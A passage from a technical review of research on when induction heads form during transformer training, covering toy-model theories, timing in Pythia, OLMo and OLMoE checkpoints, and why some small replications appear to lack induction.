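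More repetition did not bring the onset forward in the filtered CC100 runs, even though one would expect the benefit of repetition within the context to carry over to text. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the filter mainly raised the share of passages that contained something to copy, whereas B raises the number of copies within a sequence. The toy analysis also assumes that every update follows the average gradient over all possible sequences, which leaves no noise for a larger batch to reduce. The theory therefore can't explain why batch size affects the onset in language models.

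### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

The feedback between w and Δa suggests that a jump can arise from parts that would each develop smoothly if the others were already in place. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this directly for the induction circuit, using a method the researchers call clamping. They replaced parts of the network's internal computation with ideal values throughout training, and the network learned the rest.

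The network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. It saw two handwritten characters with labels and had to label a third, which was of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them was useless. Without clamping, the network soon learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the context, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then rose to nearly 100%. For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only the strongest head in the second layer:

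| Part supplied in advance | Part left to training | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | long plateau, then a jump |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | almost unchanged |
| the complete previous-token head | matching and copying | a much sharper jump |
| the previous-token head and matching | copying | smooth fall, no plateau |
| copying | the previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a quick jump |
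| the previous-token head and copying | matching | nearly smooth fall |

The researchers conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, a step that matches the current token to what that head wrote, and a step that copies the label to the output. The same behavior appears when training must bring a product a · b · c to a target value. If all three factors start near zero, changing any one of them hardly changes the product, so all three grow slowly. If two are fixed at their final values, the third approaches its target smoothly.

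The evidence is most direct for copying and matching, which the researchers trained in isolation. These runs did not isolate the previous-token head in the same way, so its smooth development is partly inferred. The supplied values also made the task slightly easier because they kept the current token and its predecessor separate, whereas a real network has to store both in the same vector.

Clamping also gives different results from measuring the components during an ordinary run. When the researchers took checkpoints from normal training and supplied ideal matching only at test time, copying seemed to appear suddenly too. A sudden rise in one component's score therefore doesn't show that the component is hard to learn, because the others may have delayed it.

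Adding more kinds of characters delayed only matching, while adding more labels delayed only copying. The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction in language models by making copying harder. The associative recall law is consistent with this, since the wait grows with vocabulary size. But both tasks train the network only on the final answer, whereas a language model may already have built the previous-token head through ordinary text prediction.

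The number of heads had some effect on timing. Any single head in the second layer could learn the task by itself, but the jump came later than with all eight. The extra heads mattered little once the full network was trained, since removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. More width may therefore make induction appear somewhat earlier without determining whether it appears at all.

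### Why the wait grows with the square of the context

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines which weights change when an induction head forms. The task again consists of N labeled items, followed by a repeat of one of them, whose label the model must give. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and it stores each layer's output separately instead of adding the outputs together. All weights start at zero.

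With vectors of D numbers, this model has 28 · D² weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that, however large D is, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, each described by one number. In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label paired with the matching item, and one sends that label to the output. The first two have the same roles as the two adjustable numbers in Reddy's reduced model, but here they emerge from training the full set of weights. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly earlier.

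They then calculated how long each of the three takes to reach one half, assuming that only these three can change:

1. The output connection develops in a time proportional to N. Untrained attention layers return an average over the context, which contains the right label, so passing that average on already lowers the loss a little.
2. Matching takes a time proportional to N². An untrained first layer gives each label an average of everything so far. This average includes the label's own item, which is more diluted in the averages at later labels. The second layer can use the difference, but it is very small when N is large.
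3. Attention to the preceding item comes last. By then the other two connections are in place, so a small improvement has a large effect on the loss and the rest happens quickly.

In this model, the attention that defines a previous-token head forms last, even though the induction head depends on it. The total wait is proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it four times as long. The measured exponent for associative recall is 2.25, close to the model's exponent of 2. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that two attention patterns together cause the steep dependence, and the proof supports this for a simplified model.

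In GPT-2 models trained on text, by contrast, induction appeared after fewer updates when contexts were longer. The toy sequences contain one question whatever their length, so extra pairs only add distractors. Distractors should also slow learning on text, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that they delay the onset at the longest contexts. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clusters of related items help because they shorten the effective context. Their timing proof can't test this because it assumes that the answer is always in the last pair. It also assumes that the vectors for all items, labels and positions are orthogonal, which is impossible in GPT-2 because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions.

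### A threshold in the number of sequences

All these analyses measure the wait in training time. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, instead asked how many different training sequences a model needs. They studied only the first half of the circuit, using a single attention head that must output the previous token at every position. They call this a copy head, but it is a previous-token head.

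Their theory is Bayesian. It gives each possible attention pattern a probability that depends on how many settings of the weights produce it and on how well it fits P training sequences. Uniform attention needs no differences between scores, so a great many settings with small weights produce it. To concentrate on one of L positions, the head needs a difference in scores of about ln L, and the penalty for this grows with the square of the difference. The benefit of fitting the data grows with P/L. Setting the two equal gives a threshold of roughly

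P ∝ L · (ln L)²

At the threshold, the most probable attention pattern switches from uniform attention to attention to the previous token, with no intermediate patterns. In experiments, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 sequences, and networks trained with Adam agreed closely with the theory. According to the leading term, lengthening sequences from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens would raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.4.

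The abruptness depends on the softmax function. With linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, the model first learned to attend to all positions equally and then shifted gradually towards the previous token as P increased.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that observable quantities give no warning of the onset in ordinary transformers. But their result concerns the best solution for a given amount of data, not changes during a single run. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, w grows throughout the plateau, so someone who knew to measure this internal quantity could anticipate the jump.

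The theory also implies that below the threshold, repeating the same sequences should not produce a previous-token head. If this holds for text, the amount of unique text could limit induction separately from the number of updates. Single-epoch training can't separate these limits because every update uses new text. Training models for the same number of updates on different amounts of unique text could test this.

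The threshold itself doesn't transfer to language models. The theory assumes very wide vectors, strong regularisation (a pressure towards small weights) and tokens drawn independently and with equal probability. It also assumes the head is trained directly to reproduce the previous token. In a language model, a previous-token head lowers the loss only through how later layers or the output use its information, so the amount of data it needs depends on the rest of the network.

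## Onset in released model families from 14 million to 7 billion parameters

Toy models can explain why induction takes time to start, but they can't show whether that delay changes with language model size. Repeatedly training large models to find out would be very expensive, so researchers have examined models whose developers published checkpoints from training. The Pythia models suit this well because they differ mainly in size.

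### Pythia around two billion tokens

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for induction heads in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the models developed these heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first eleven were saved after 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 updates, and the rest every 1,000 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens. Gaps this wide would hide small differences in onset between model sizes.

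The measure is also indirect. Tigges and colleagues first searched each checkpoint for the circuit behind a task, a small set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on it. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to complete a span of years with a year later than the first. They then summed the induction scores of the heads in the circuit and normalised the sum across checkpoints. They note that a circuit found before the model can do the task is generally not meaningful, so their method could miss induction heads that form earlier. The normalisation also hides differences in strength between models.

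The task results suggest that more parameters speed up learning only to a point. On the task with two names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. This task also requires specialised heads other than induction heads, so the results are only indirect evidence of when induction begins.

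### Pythia-14M at intervals of 100 updates

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the losses on different tokens are linked in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. They repeatedly perturbed the weights of a checkpoint and recorded whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. If the model uses the same skill to predict both tokens, a change that damages that skill should raise both losses.

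In the published checkpoints, tokens that complete a repeated pair began to show such a link at around update 128, or 0.27 billion tokens. The link strengthened until about update 30,000 and then weakened. Lee and colleagues see this as agreeing with the earlier Pythia results, but the point Tigges and colleagues give is more than seven times as far into training. The difference probably arises because many repeated pairs in real text are common phrases. A model can learn to predict these from ordinary word statistics, so the link can appear without induction.

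To follow the transition more closely, Lee and colleagues retrained the model on The Pile with the text in a different order, saving a checkpoint every 100 updates up to update 20,000. They replaced the real test passages with repeated random sequences that shared no tokens, so common phrases couldn't link their losses. The link between losses on repeated tokens in different sequences rose suddenly, just after the induction scores of a few heads began to rise. Tokens in the first halves of the sequences showed no such change.

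This is the most detailed record of the transition in any Pythia model, but it doesn't yet test the onset law. Lee and colleagues show the onset as a curve without giving a number for it, and they don't specify the batch size or context size used in the retraining. If they kept the original batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law predicts an onset after about 400 updates, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens. Checkpoints 100 updates apart would be close enough to test that prediction.

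In a further experiment, they trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 updates. During one window of 500 updates, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete repeated pairs. A control run had no such window, and all runs started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

| Start of the window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| update 0 or 1,000 | delayed, or no stable heads |
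| update 2,000 | little effect on the timing |
| update 4,000 or 5,000 | earlier, from about update 5,000 |
| no window | heads at about update 7,000 |

Parameter count, batch size and context size were the same throughout, yet the heads appeared up to 2,000 updates earlier or failed to become stable. These settings alone therefore can't determine the onset. Each window had only one run, so different starting weights might change the timing. Still, the result suggests why extra repetition didn't change the onset in the filtered CC100 runs. The added repetition lasted for the whole of those runs, so an early delay could have cancelled a later acceleration.

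### Word statistics in three architectures

The order in which models learn ordinary word statistics depends even less on size. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Mamba and RWKV process text without standard attention heads. They compared each model's word probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from the n − 1 words before it using counts from the training text.

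Every model's predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, and then those of longer phrases of up to five words. As the resemblance to longer phrases grew, the resemblance to single words and pairs declined, with a greater decline in larger models. In runs that trained the three architectures on identical text, their predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from update 80 onwards.

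This consistency makes it more plausible that induction also starts at a similar point in models of different sizes, but doesn't prove it. The models were tested on words in single sentences, which contain little to copy, and a correlation across thousands of ordinary words could hide a large difference on the few that repeat. Mamba has no attention heads but agreed with the transformers, so models can pass through these stages without them.

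However, the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained for the comparison could help test the onset law. They include a 160-million-parameter Pythia-style transformer with six random seeds and 73 checkpoints per seed, all within the first 4,000 updates. Each batch contains 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and for this batch size the law predicts an onset after about 800 updates. Measuring prefix matching in these checkpoints would test the law on different text and a deeper model, with checkpoints much closer together than those of the original Pythia models.

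### Xu's dates for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

The strongest apparent evidence against the onset law comes from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint from June 2026. It examines Pythia 1B and two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer. It uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

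Xu tested every head on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B among random filler and ends with a second A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50, which requires the head to put about 16% of its attention on B.

| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
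|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest published checkpoint in the study | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| First third of the final induction heads pass | 0.5 billion | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Two thirds of the final heads pass | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| At least three heads of any kind pass | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Onset according to the law | 0.8 billion | 0.7–0.9 billion | 1.1–1.3 billion |

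The last row is calculated from the onset law. OLMo's checkpoints imply about 2.1 million tokens per update, and OLMoE's imply about 4.2 million. The ranges cover contexts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the longer context exceeds any used to fit the law.

Xu's main dates for the formation of induction heads are 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. OLMoE's first published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and at least five heads already passed there, so the onset could have come at any earlier point, including the one the law predicts. OLMo's date is harder to reconcile with the law because it is more than twenty times the prediction and OLMo has two earlier checkpoints.

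### Where the twentyfold gap comes from

Much of the gap comes from the choice of milestone. The law predicts when the best head's score begins to rise, whereas the OLMo figure of 23 billion tokens marks when three heads have exceeded a fairly high threshold. One slow head can delay this milestone even if another has been copying for a long time.

The choice of checkpoints can make the estimated onset much later, as it does for Pythia 1B. The main series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. The selectivity of the best final head rises from 3.9 to 172 over that interval, so Xu dates the head to about 6 billion tokens. But a separate check of the method includes the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the highest selectivity in the model is already 125. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold by about a third of the token count estimated from the main series.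 The best final head had a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens, so the values fit a rise that began near the predicted 0.8 billion. This agreement isn't an independent confirmation, because Pythia 1B was one of the models in the fit.

The choice of threshold matters much less for Pythia, because its selectivity climbed from 3.9 to over 100 within about one doubling of the training text. Thresholds of 30 and 100 would therefore give almost the same onset. A lower threshold would make OLMo's onset substantially earlier only if its heads strengthened much more slowly than Pythia's.

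For OLMo, Xu gives conflicting accounts of the early checkpoints. The recall figures in the table show one of the three final heads passing at 2 billion tokens and a second at 10 billion, but elsewhere Xu says that induction first appears at about 10 billion, with a single head. Xu also says that no early head later drops out and that the third final head passes only at the end of training, which contradicts the count of three passing heads at 23 billion tokens.

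If the recall figures are right, the conflict with the law largely disappears. One head already passes at OLMo's earliest checkpoint, so the onset came before 2 billion tokens and could have come at 0.8 billion. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their fit because they expected its first checkpoint to come after the onset. But the recall figures also show a Pythia head passing at 0.5 billion tokens, long before any head passes in Xu's other account, so they may include an occasional false positive.

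If OLMo's first head did pass at 10 billion tokens, part of the gap between OLMo and Pythia would remain. Pythia, with the same number of tokens per update, had strong heads by 2.1 billion tokens, while OLMo would have had none at 2 billion. Differences in the learning-rate schedule could contribute to the gap, as they may have in the 2022 models.

The test itself could also explain the difference between OLMo and Pythia. On a repeated random sequence, a head can match several preceding tokens at once, but Xu's sequences contain a single repeated token, which heads that look for longer matches may miss. The test is hard, and even the fully trained models rank the right token first only 4–5% of the time. But it was equally hard for Pythia, so it can explain the difference only if OLMo relies more on longer matches.

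The training text is a less convincing explanation. Xu names DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, as the corpus of both OLMo models and attributes differences between Pythia and OLMo to it. The corpus of OLMo 1B needs confirming, because the same institute also built Dolma, whose three trillion tokens are about as many as the model saw. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, since the two models also differ in design and OLMo has twice as many heads per layer. The Pile is unusually repetitive, which could help Pythia, but small models trained on CC100, which is less repetitive than Dolma, start induction well before 1 billion tokens.

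The missing checkpoints and the strict milestone can therefore explain the whole gap, though the figures are inconsistent enough that a real delay of several billion tokens is still possible. Scoring every head in OLMo's 2-billion-token checkpoint on a repeated random sequence would largely settle this. Strong heads would confirm that the onset came earlier. If no head scored above chance, the law would be wrong for OLMo by at least a factor of two.

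### Which heads remain

Even where induction appears at a similar point, the heads responsible for it can change. Xu compared the heads that passed at the first successful checkpoint with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The following counts fit the reported overlaps and the descriptions of individual heads:

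| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The overlaps are similar, but the heads changed in different ways. OLMo kept its early head and added two, while Pythia and OLMoE each lost three of their five early heads. With so few heads, a single borderline case can also change the overlap noticeably. One of the heads that Pythia lost ended up close to the threshold, and counting it as a final head would raise Pythia's overlap to 0.5. Across thresholds from 30 to 100, Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5.

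Removing Pythia's three lost heads lowered accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but made no difference by the end of training. By then, all three had become attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Removing OLMoE's three lost heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at the earlier checkpoint and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end. Two of them had started attending from a token to its previous occurrence instead of to the token after that occurrence. This is a step in the position-based version of the induction circuit, although Xu doesn't trace how later heads use the result. A head can therefore fail the test for induction heads and still contribute to induction.

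The accuracy figures don't quite support Xu's conclusion that the ability stays stable while the heads change. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10% before the removal, yet it was 4–5% at the end of training. The models seem to have become less likely to copy after a single random pair, perhaps because such a pair is weak evidence in ordinary text. Accuracy on longer repeated sequences might not show the same decline.

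### What size seems to change

All three of Xu's models use about a billion parameters per token, so they can't show how turnover depends on size. Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence, finding that circuits in the larger Pythia models they studied contained more components and changed less during training. These circuits include MLP blocks and other kinds of heads, so the result makes it likely, but doesn't directly show, that larger models have more induction heads.

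In the final Pythia 1B model, three of 128 heads have a selectivity of at least 50, but 33 exceed about 2, a level reached by chance in only 1% of cases. After 2.1 billion training tokens, 20 heads were already above chance. A larger model could therefore gain weakly selective heads without gaining any strongly selective ones.

There is less evidence on how model size affects the strength of induction heads. The selectivity of Pythia 1B's best head stayed between about 150 and 180 from 6 billion tokens to the end of training, but in the 3-million-parameter model of Lee and colleagues, the best induction score peaked at around update 9,000 and then fell. This may be because small models have so few heads that training reuses them for other purposes, while larger models have enough for some to remain induction heads. However, the two models differ in much more than size, and each result comes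 from a single run. The Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters are each available with nine additional random seeds, so researchers could measure the number, strength and turnover of induction heads at each size and check whether the differences between sizes exceed the variation between seeds.

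## Small replications in which induction is missing

There are few well-documented runs in which a small model lacks induction. The closest matches come from two studies of memory in language models and one of the GPT-2 runs used to establish the onset law, and several of these models have weak induction rather than none. This is too little evidence for a general claim about small models, but it shows that different causes can produce the same apparent failure.

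In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) trained transformers of four depths on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared them with OpenAI's original GPT-2. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 on the same collection, which is 117 million tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. They also trained the smaller size on two samples of FineWeb. All these models have a context size of 1,024 tokens, as does the large-batch run of Aoyama and colleagues.

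| Run | Layers | Width | Parameters | Training text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armeni and colleagues | 1 | 768 | 30 million | Wikitext-103 | order of repeated nouns | no effect |
| same | 3 | 768 | 44 million | Wikitext-103 | same | no effect |
| same | 12 | 768 | 108 million | Wikitext-103 | same | weak effect |
| same, OpenAI's GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 124 million | 8 million web documents | same | strong effect |
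| Mistry and colleagues | 12 | 768 | 124 million | Wikitext-103 | average induction score (chance: 0.0007) | 0.0024 |
| same | 24 | 1,024 | 353 million | Wikitext-103 | same | 0.0012 |
| same | 12 | 768 | 124 million | FineWeb, 10 billion tokens | same | 0.05 |
| Aoyama and colleagues, batch size 512 | 2 | 768 | 50 million | CC100, 1 billion tokens | recall accuracy | seemingly none |
| same run | 2 | 768 | 50 million | same | mean rank | abrupt improvement |

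The run with a batch size of 512 lasted one epoch, and Aoyama and colleagues trained that configuration with three seeds. Each of the other rows describes a single model. The one-layer model lacks induction because an ordinary single layer doesn't have the keys that induction requires. The other models all have enough layers for induction.

### Repeated nouns in any order

Armeni and colleagues tested their models on short stories in which someone writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list contained the same ten nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or different nouns. The researchers divided the average surprisal (the loss in bits) of the nouns in the second list by that in the first, leaving out the first noun of each list. A ratio of 100% means that the first list did not help the model predict the nouns in the second.

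Order matters here because a model can make all recent words more probable without using information about which word followed which. The three-layer model had a ratio of 85% whether or not the nouns kept their order. The 12-layer model had ratios of 88% for the original order, 92% for a new order and 99% for different nouns. GPT-2 had ratios of 2%, 58% and 96%, respectively.

However, commas separate the nouns, so the test requires more than basic induction. When the model predicts a noun, the current token is a comma, and earlier commas preceded almost every noun in the list. Basic induction would therefore make all these nouns more probable. To pick the right one, the model has to match two tokens, the previous noun and the comma, as in the pattern "A B C … A B". A three-layer model with basic induction heads could have the same ratio for both orders, so the result doesn't prove that the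 model lacked them.

The small model probably had no strong induction heads. Guessing evenly among ten nouns gives a surprisal of only 3.3 bits, and an arbitrary noun from a large vocabulary usually has a far higher surprisal, so good basic induction should have lowered the surprisal by much more than 15%. A smaller reduction may not require matching. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled the matrices that produce GPT-2's queries and keys, the model still had a ratio of 90% on lists of related nouns and was not sensitive to order.

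The two 12-layer models are the most informative pair because their layers are the same size. GPT-2 has 16 million more parameters, but its larger vocabulary accounts for them. Depth and width therefore can't explain why GPT-2 recalled the list almost perfectly and the Wikitext model barely used it. GPT-2's training text was much larger and more varied, and its number of updates probably differed too. Changing "Mary" to "John" weakened the Wikitext model's recall but didn't change GPT-2's, so part of the gap may arise because the test looks unlike anything in Wikipedia.

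Among the models trained on Wikitext-103, sensitivity to order emerged gradually at 6 and 12 layers. Armeni and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. Testing the three-layer model on a repeated random sequence without commas would show whether it lacked induction or only the ability to make the longer match.

### Weak heads in an average

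Mistry and colleagues measured induction directly in the attention heads. They put the 500 most frequent tokens in random order, repeated the sequence, and scored each head by the share of its total attention in the prompt that went to the induction targets. The 12-layer model trained on Wikitext-103 had an average score of 0.0024 after 4,000 updates. The same architecture reached 0.016 when trained on one billion tokens of FineWeb and 0.05 when trained on ten billion.

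These scores look like almost complete failure, but the scale is unusual. Only the second half of the prompt has targets, so a perfect head would score about 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score

ln 2 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0007

which is also the average before training. Doubling a score gives a rough equivalent of the prefix-matching score, or about 0.5% of the attention for the Wikitext model and 10% for the model with ten billion tokens.

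The choice of heads lowers the average further. Mistry and colleagues compared each head's attention to 21 positions, from ten before the earlier copy of the current token to ten after it. They counted a head as an induction head if the position immediately after the earlier copy scored highest. A head with no systematic preference has about a 1 in 21 chance of passing, so about 7 of the 144 heads should pass by chance. Before training, 4 passed, and after training on Wikitext-103, 20 did. One head with 7% of its attention on the targets and nineteen heads at chance would produce the same average of 0.0024.

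Other measurements suggest that the model did have some induction. The number of heads that passed jumped from 3 to 19 between updates 500 and 1,000. After about 1,000 updates, the models also became roughly ten times more likely to follow a token from a random list with the next token on that list. This tendency disappeared when Mistry and colleagues removed the heads with scores above 0.01. Removing the same number of other heads did much less damage, although the difference was clearer for the FineWeb models.

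GPT-2 medium has almost three times as many parameters as the smaller model, but its average score on Wikitext-103 was half as high, and a similar share of its heads passed the test. The average obscures strong heads in both models, so it doesn't show which model's best head scored higher.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. Mistry and colleagues multiplied the position vectors by a constant, which had a large effect on induction. With a factor of 0.5, the average induction score was 0.0006, no better than chance. With a factor of 2, it was 0.0055. Perplexity, a measure of overall prediction error, stayed between 19.7 and 19.8 in all five versions. Two replications with the same layers, text and overall performance could therefore get different induction results because they encode position differently.

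The two FineWeb models suggest that more text strengthens induction, but they don't show why. Mistry and colleagues used nanoGPT, a public training program that by default processes about half a million tokens per update. If they kept that setting, 10,000 updates made about five passes through the smaller sample and covered half of the larger one. Repeated text could then explain some of the gap. But the scores already differed at update 1,000 (0.008 and 0.03), when both models would still have been in their first pass, so chance differences between the two runs may also contribute.

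### Accuracy near zero while the rank improves

Induction would have seemed to be missing from the large-batch run of Aoyama and colleagues if accuracy had been the only measure, but the mean rank and the heads' scores both rose. For a batch size of 512 and a context size of 1,024, the separate equations for each measure predict that the mean rank starts to improve after about 630 updates, prefix matching after 780 and accuracy after 1,180. The run had only about 1,900 updates, and the learning rate was falling throughout the second half, so accuracy had little time to rise. The figure of 1,180 is uncertain because the start of a rise is hard to locate in a nearly flat curve.

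Mean rank has the opposite weakness, because it can improve without induction. Suppose a model ranks every token from the prompt above all others, regardless of their order. On a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, the right token would have an average rank of about 25, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing. The three-layer model of Armeni and colleagues may have done something similar on a small scale. An improved mean rank is therefore convincing evidence of induction only alongside evidence from the heads, as in the large-batch run, or if the improvement disappears when the second copy is shuffled.

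### The same 100 million tokens at different batch sizes

Even with sensitive measures, a run can end before induction starts. Take the two-layer GPT-2 model of Aoyama and colleagues, a context size of 1,024 and 100 million tokens of CC100, and assume that the onset comes after as many updates as in their billion-token runs:

| Batch size | Updates in one pass | Updates before onset | Passes needed |
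|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,100 | 3,200 | 0.5 |
| 128 | 760 | 970 | 1.3 |
| 512 | 190 | 810 | 4.3 |

After one pass over the same text, the model with a batch size of 16 should have induction and the one with a batch size of 512 should not, even though both have the same number of layers and parameters. A researcher who saw only the second model might blame its size or the small corpus, when it had received less than a quarter of the updates it needed.

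A shorter schedule could shift these numbers. In the original billion-token run with a batch size of 16, the learning rate was still close to its maximum at the onset. If the same cosine curve is compressed into 100 million tokens and ends at zero, the learning rate is below half its maximum by update 3,200. A rough correction is to assume that the onset depends on the sum of the learning rates over all updates so far. The onset then moves to about update 4,200, which still leaves 1,900 updates. Under the same assumption, the model with a batch size of 512 would need eight passes instead of five.

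One pass through 10 million tokens at a batch size of 16 provides only 610 updates, so the model would need more than five passes to reach the onset of induction. A smaller batch or shorter context would help only to a point. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, induction never started before about 20 million tokens, so a single pass through 10 million would have been too short for any of them.

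A model may look well trained even if its training stopped before induction heads formed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer attention-only models as they trained on part of The Pile in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The models first learned pairs of tokens, and at this stage they behaved much like models with no attention layers. They then learned longer phrases, including phrases with gaps, and behaved much like models with one attention layer. Previous-token heads developed next, and induction heads followed in a separate stage.

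This order can help diagnose a failed replication. If the model has clear previous-token heads but no induction heads, training may have stopped between the last two stages, and the obvious next step is to train for longer. If it has neither, it may have had too few updates, but the cause could also be a single layer, a short context or text with little to copy. This check probably works only for models trained on ordinary text, because attention to the preceding item formed last in the toy model of Muşat and colleagues.

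### When the same text comes round again

Extra passes over the same text provide more updates, but they can also lead the model to memorise it. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by never repeating text, which is often impractical in a small replication. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured the harm from repetition in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared once, and the rest was a small sample repeated many times.

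Repeating part of the training data a few times or a very large number of times did little harm, but the damage could be severe in between. When 10% of an 800-million-parameter model's training tokens came from a sample repeated about 100 times, its loss on new text rose nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. The damage peaked when the model had almost memorised the repeated sample. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising it used up much of the model's capacity.

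Repeated training text harmed copying more than general prediction. The researchers tested copying with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens, with the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size trained without repeated text. On general text, the same amount of repetition was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most a factor of 1.15. In the worst cases, the loss didn't fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

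The heads showed a similar but smaller effect. With 3% repeated text, prefix-matching scores fell on average to those of models 1.47 times smaller, though the paper also gives a factor of 2 in one place. The most extreme result came from a 1.5-million-parameter model trained on 50% repeated text. Its prefix-matching score dropped sharply, it could no longer copy paragraphs, and its overall performance fell to that of a model with about 30,000 parameters. Someone who tested only this model could easily conclude that 1.5 million parameters are too few for induction.

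The harmful number of repeats depends on model size. Hernandez and colleagues describe the range with two power laws, where N is the number of parameters and the damage is at least half its maximum between the two values:

lower limit = 4.2 million / N^0.56

upper limit = 51 million / N^0.50

This gives about 200 to 7,000 repeats for a model with 50 million parameters and about 120 to 4,600 for GPT-2 small. With nanoGPT's default batch, the Wikitext model of Mistry and colleagues made about 17 passes, which is well below these ranges. Five or eight passes through 100 million tokens would be too. These limits make a handful of epochs a weak explanation for a complete absence of induction, but they don't guarantee that a small corpus is safe, because they come from much longer runs in which part of the text was always new.

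Hernandez and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so their results don't show whether repeated text delays the onset of induction. Later toy experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest that repetition can bring the onset forward, since repetition across sequences shortened the plateau, though it slowed learning later. The two findings are compatible, because a little repetition could help a model find the right attention pattern, while much more makes memorising the text worthwhile.

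### How narrow a model can be

None of these language-model experiments found a minimum width for induction. Aoyama and colleagues used GPT-2 models at least 768 numbers wide, and Armeni and colleagues varied the depth but kept the width at 768. Xu and colleagues found the clearest failure in a narrow model, on a synthetic task with vectors of 8 numbers, far fewer than in most language models.

Induction has appeared in a few small models. Lee and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model formed induction heads on text. Hernandez and colleagues saw prefix matching drop sharply at 1.5 million parameters when the training text repeated, which implies that a model of that size can score considerably higher without the repetition. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to width, because a narrow model with many layers can have as many parameters as a wide one with few.

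Character-level models, whose tokens are single letters and punctuation marks, can have induction heads too. *An induction head in disguise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one in a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer, trained on texts by Nietzsche. The matrices in its heads have rank 64, which suggests a width of 256 if the model follows the standard design.

The post identifies the head in two steps. The first uses a matrix that gives, for every pair of characters, how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. If λ stands for the eigenvalues of this matrix, the copying score is

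copying score = Σ Re(λ) / Σ |λ|

where Re(λ) is the real part of λ. A score near 1 means that the head mostly promotes the characters it attends to. One head scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. The second step tested where that head attends. When a repeated word in the prompt changed from "cat" to "dog", its attention moved from "a" to "o", the character after the earlier copy of the current one.

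The test used only a handful of prompts, and the head missed the target on one of them. Still, it shows that induction can appear in a fairly narrow model with a small vocabulary of characters. A copying score alone wasn't enough to identify what the head did, because the first step suggested that it paired quotation marks, and only the attention patterns showed that it was following repeated characters.

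### A replication that separates size from data

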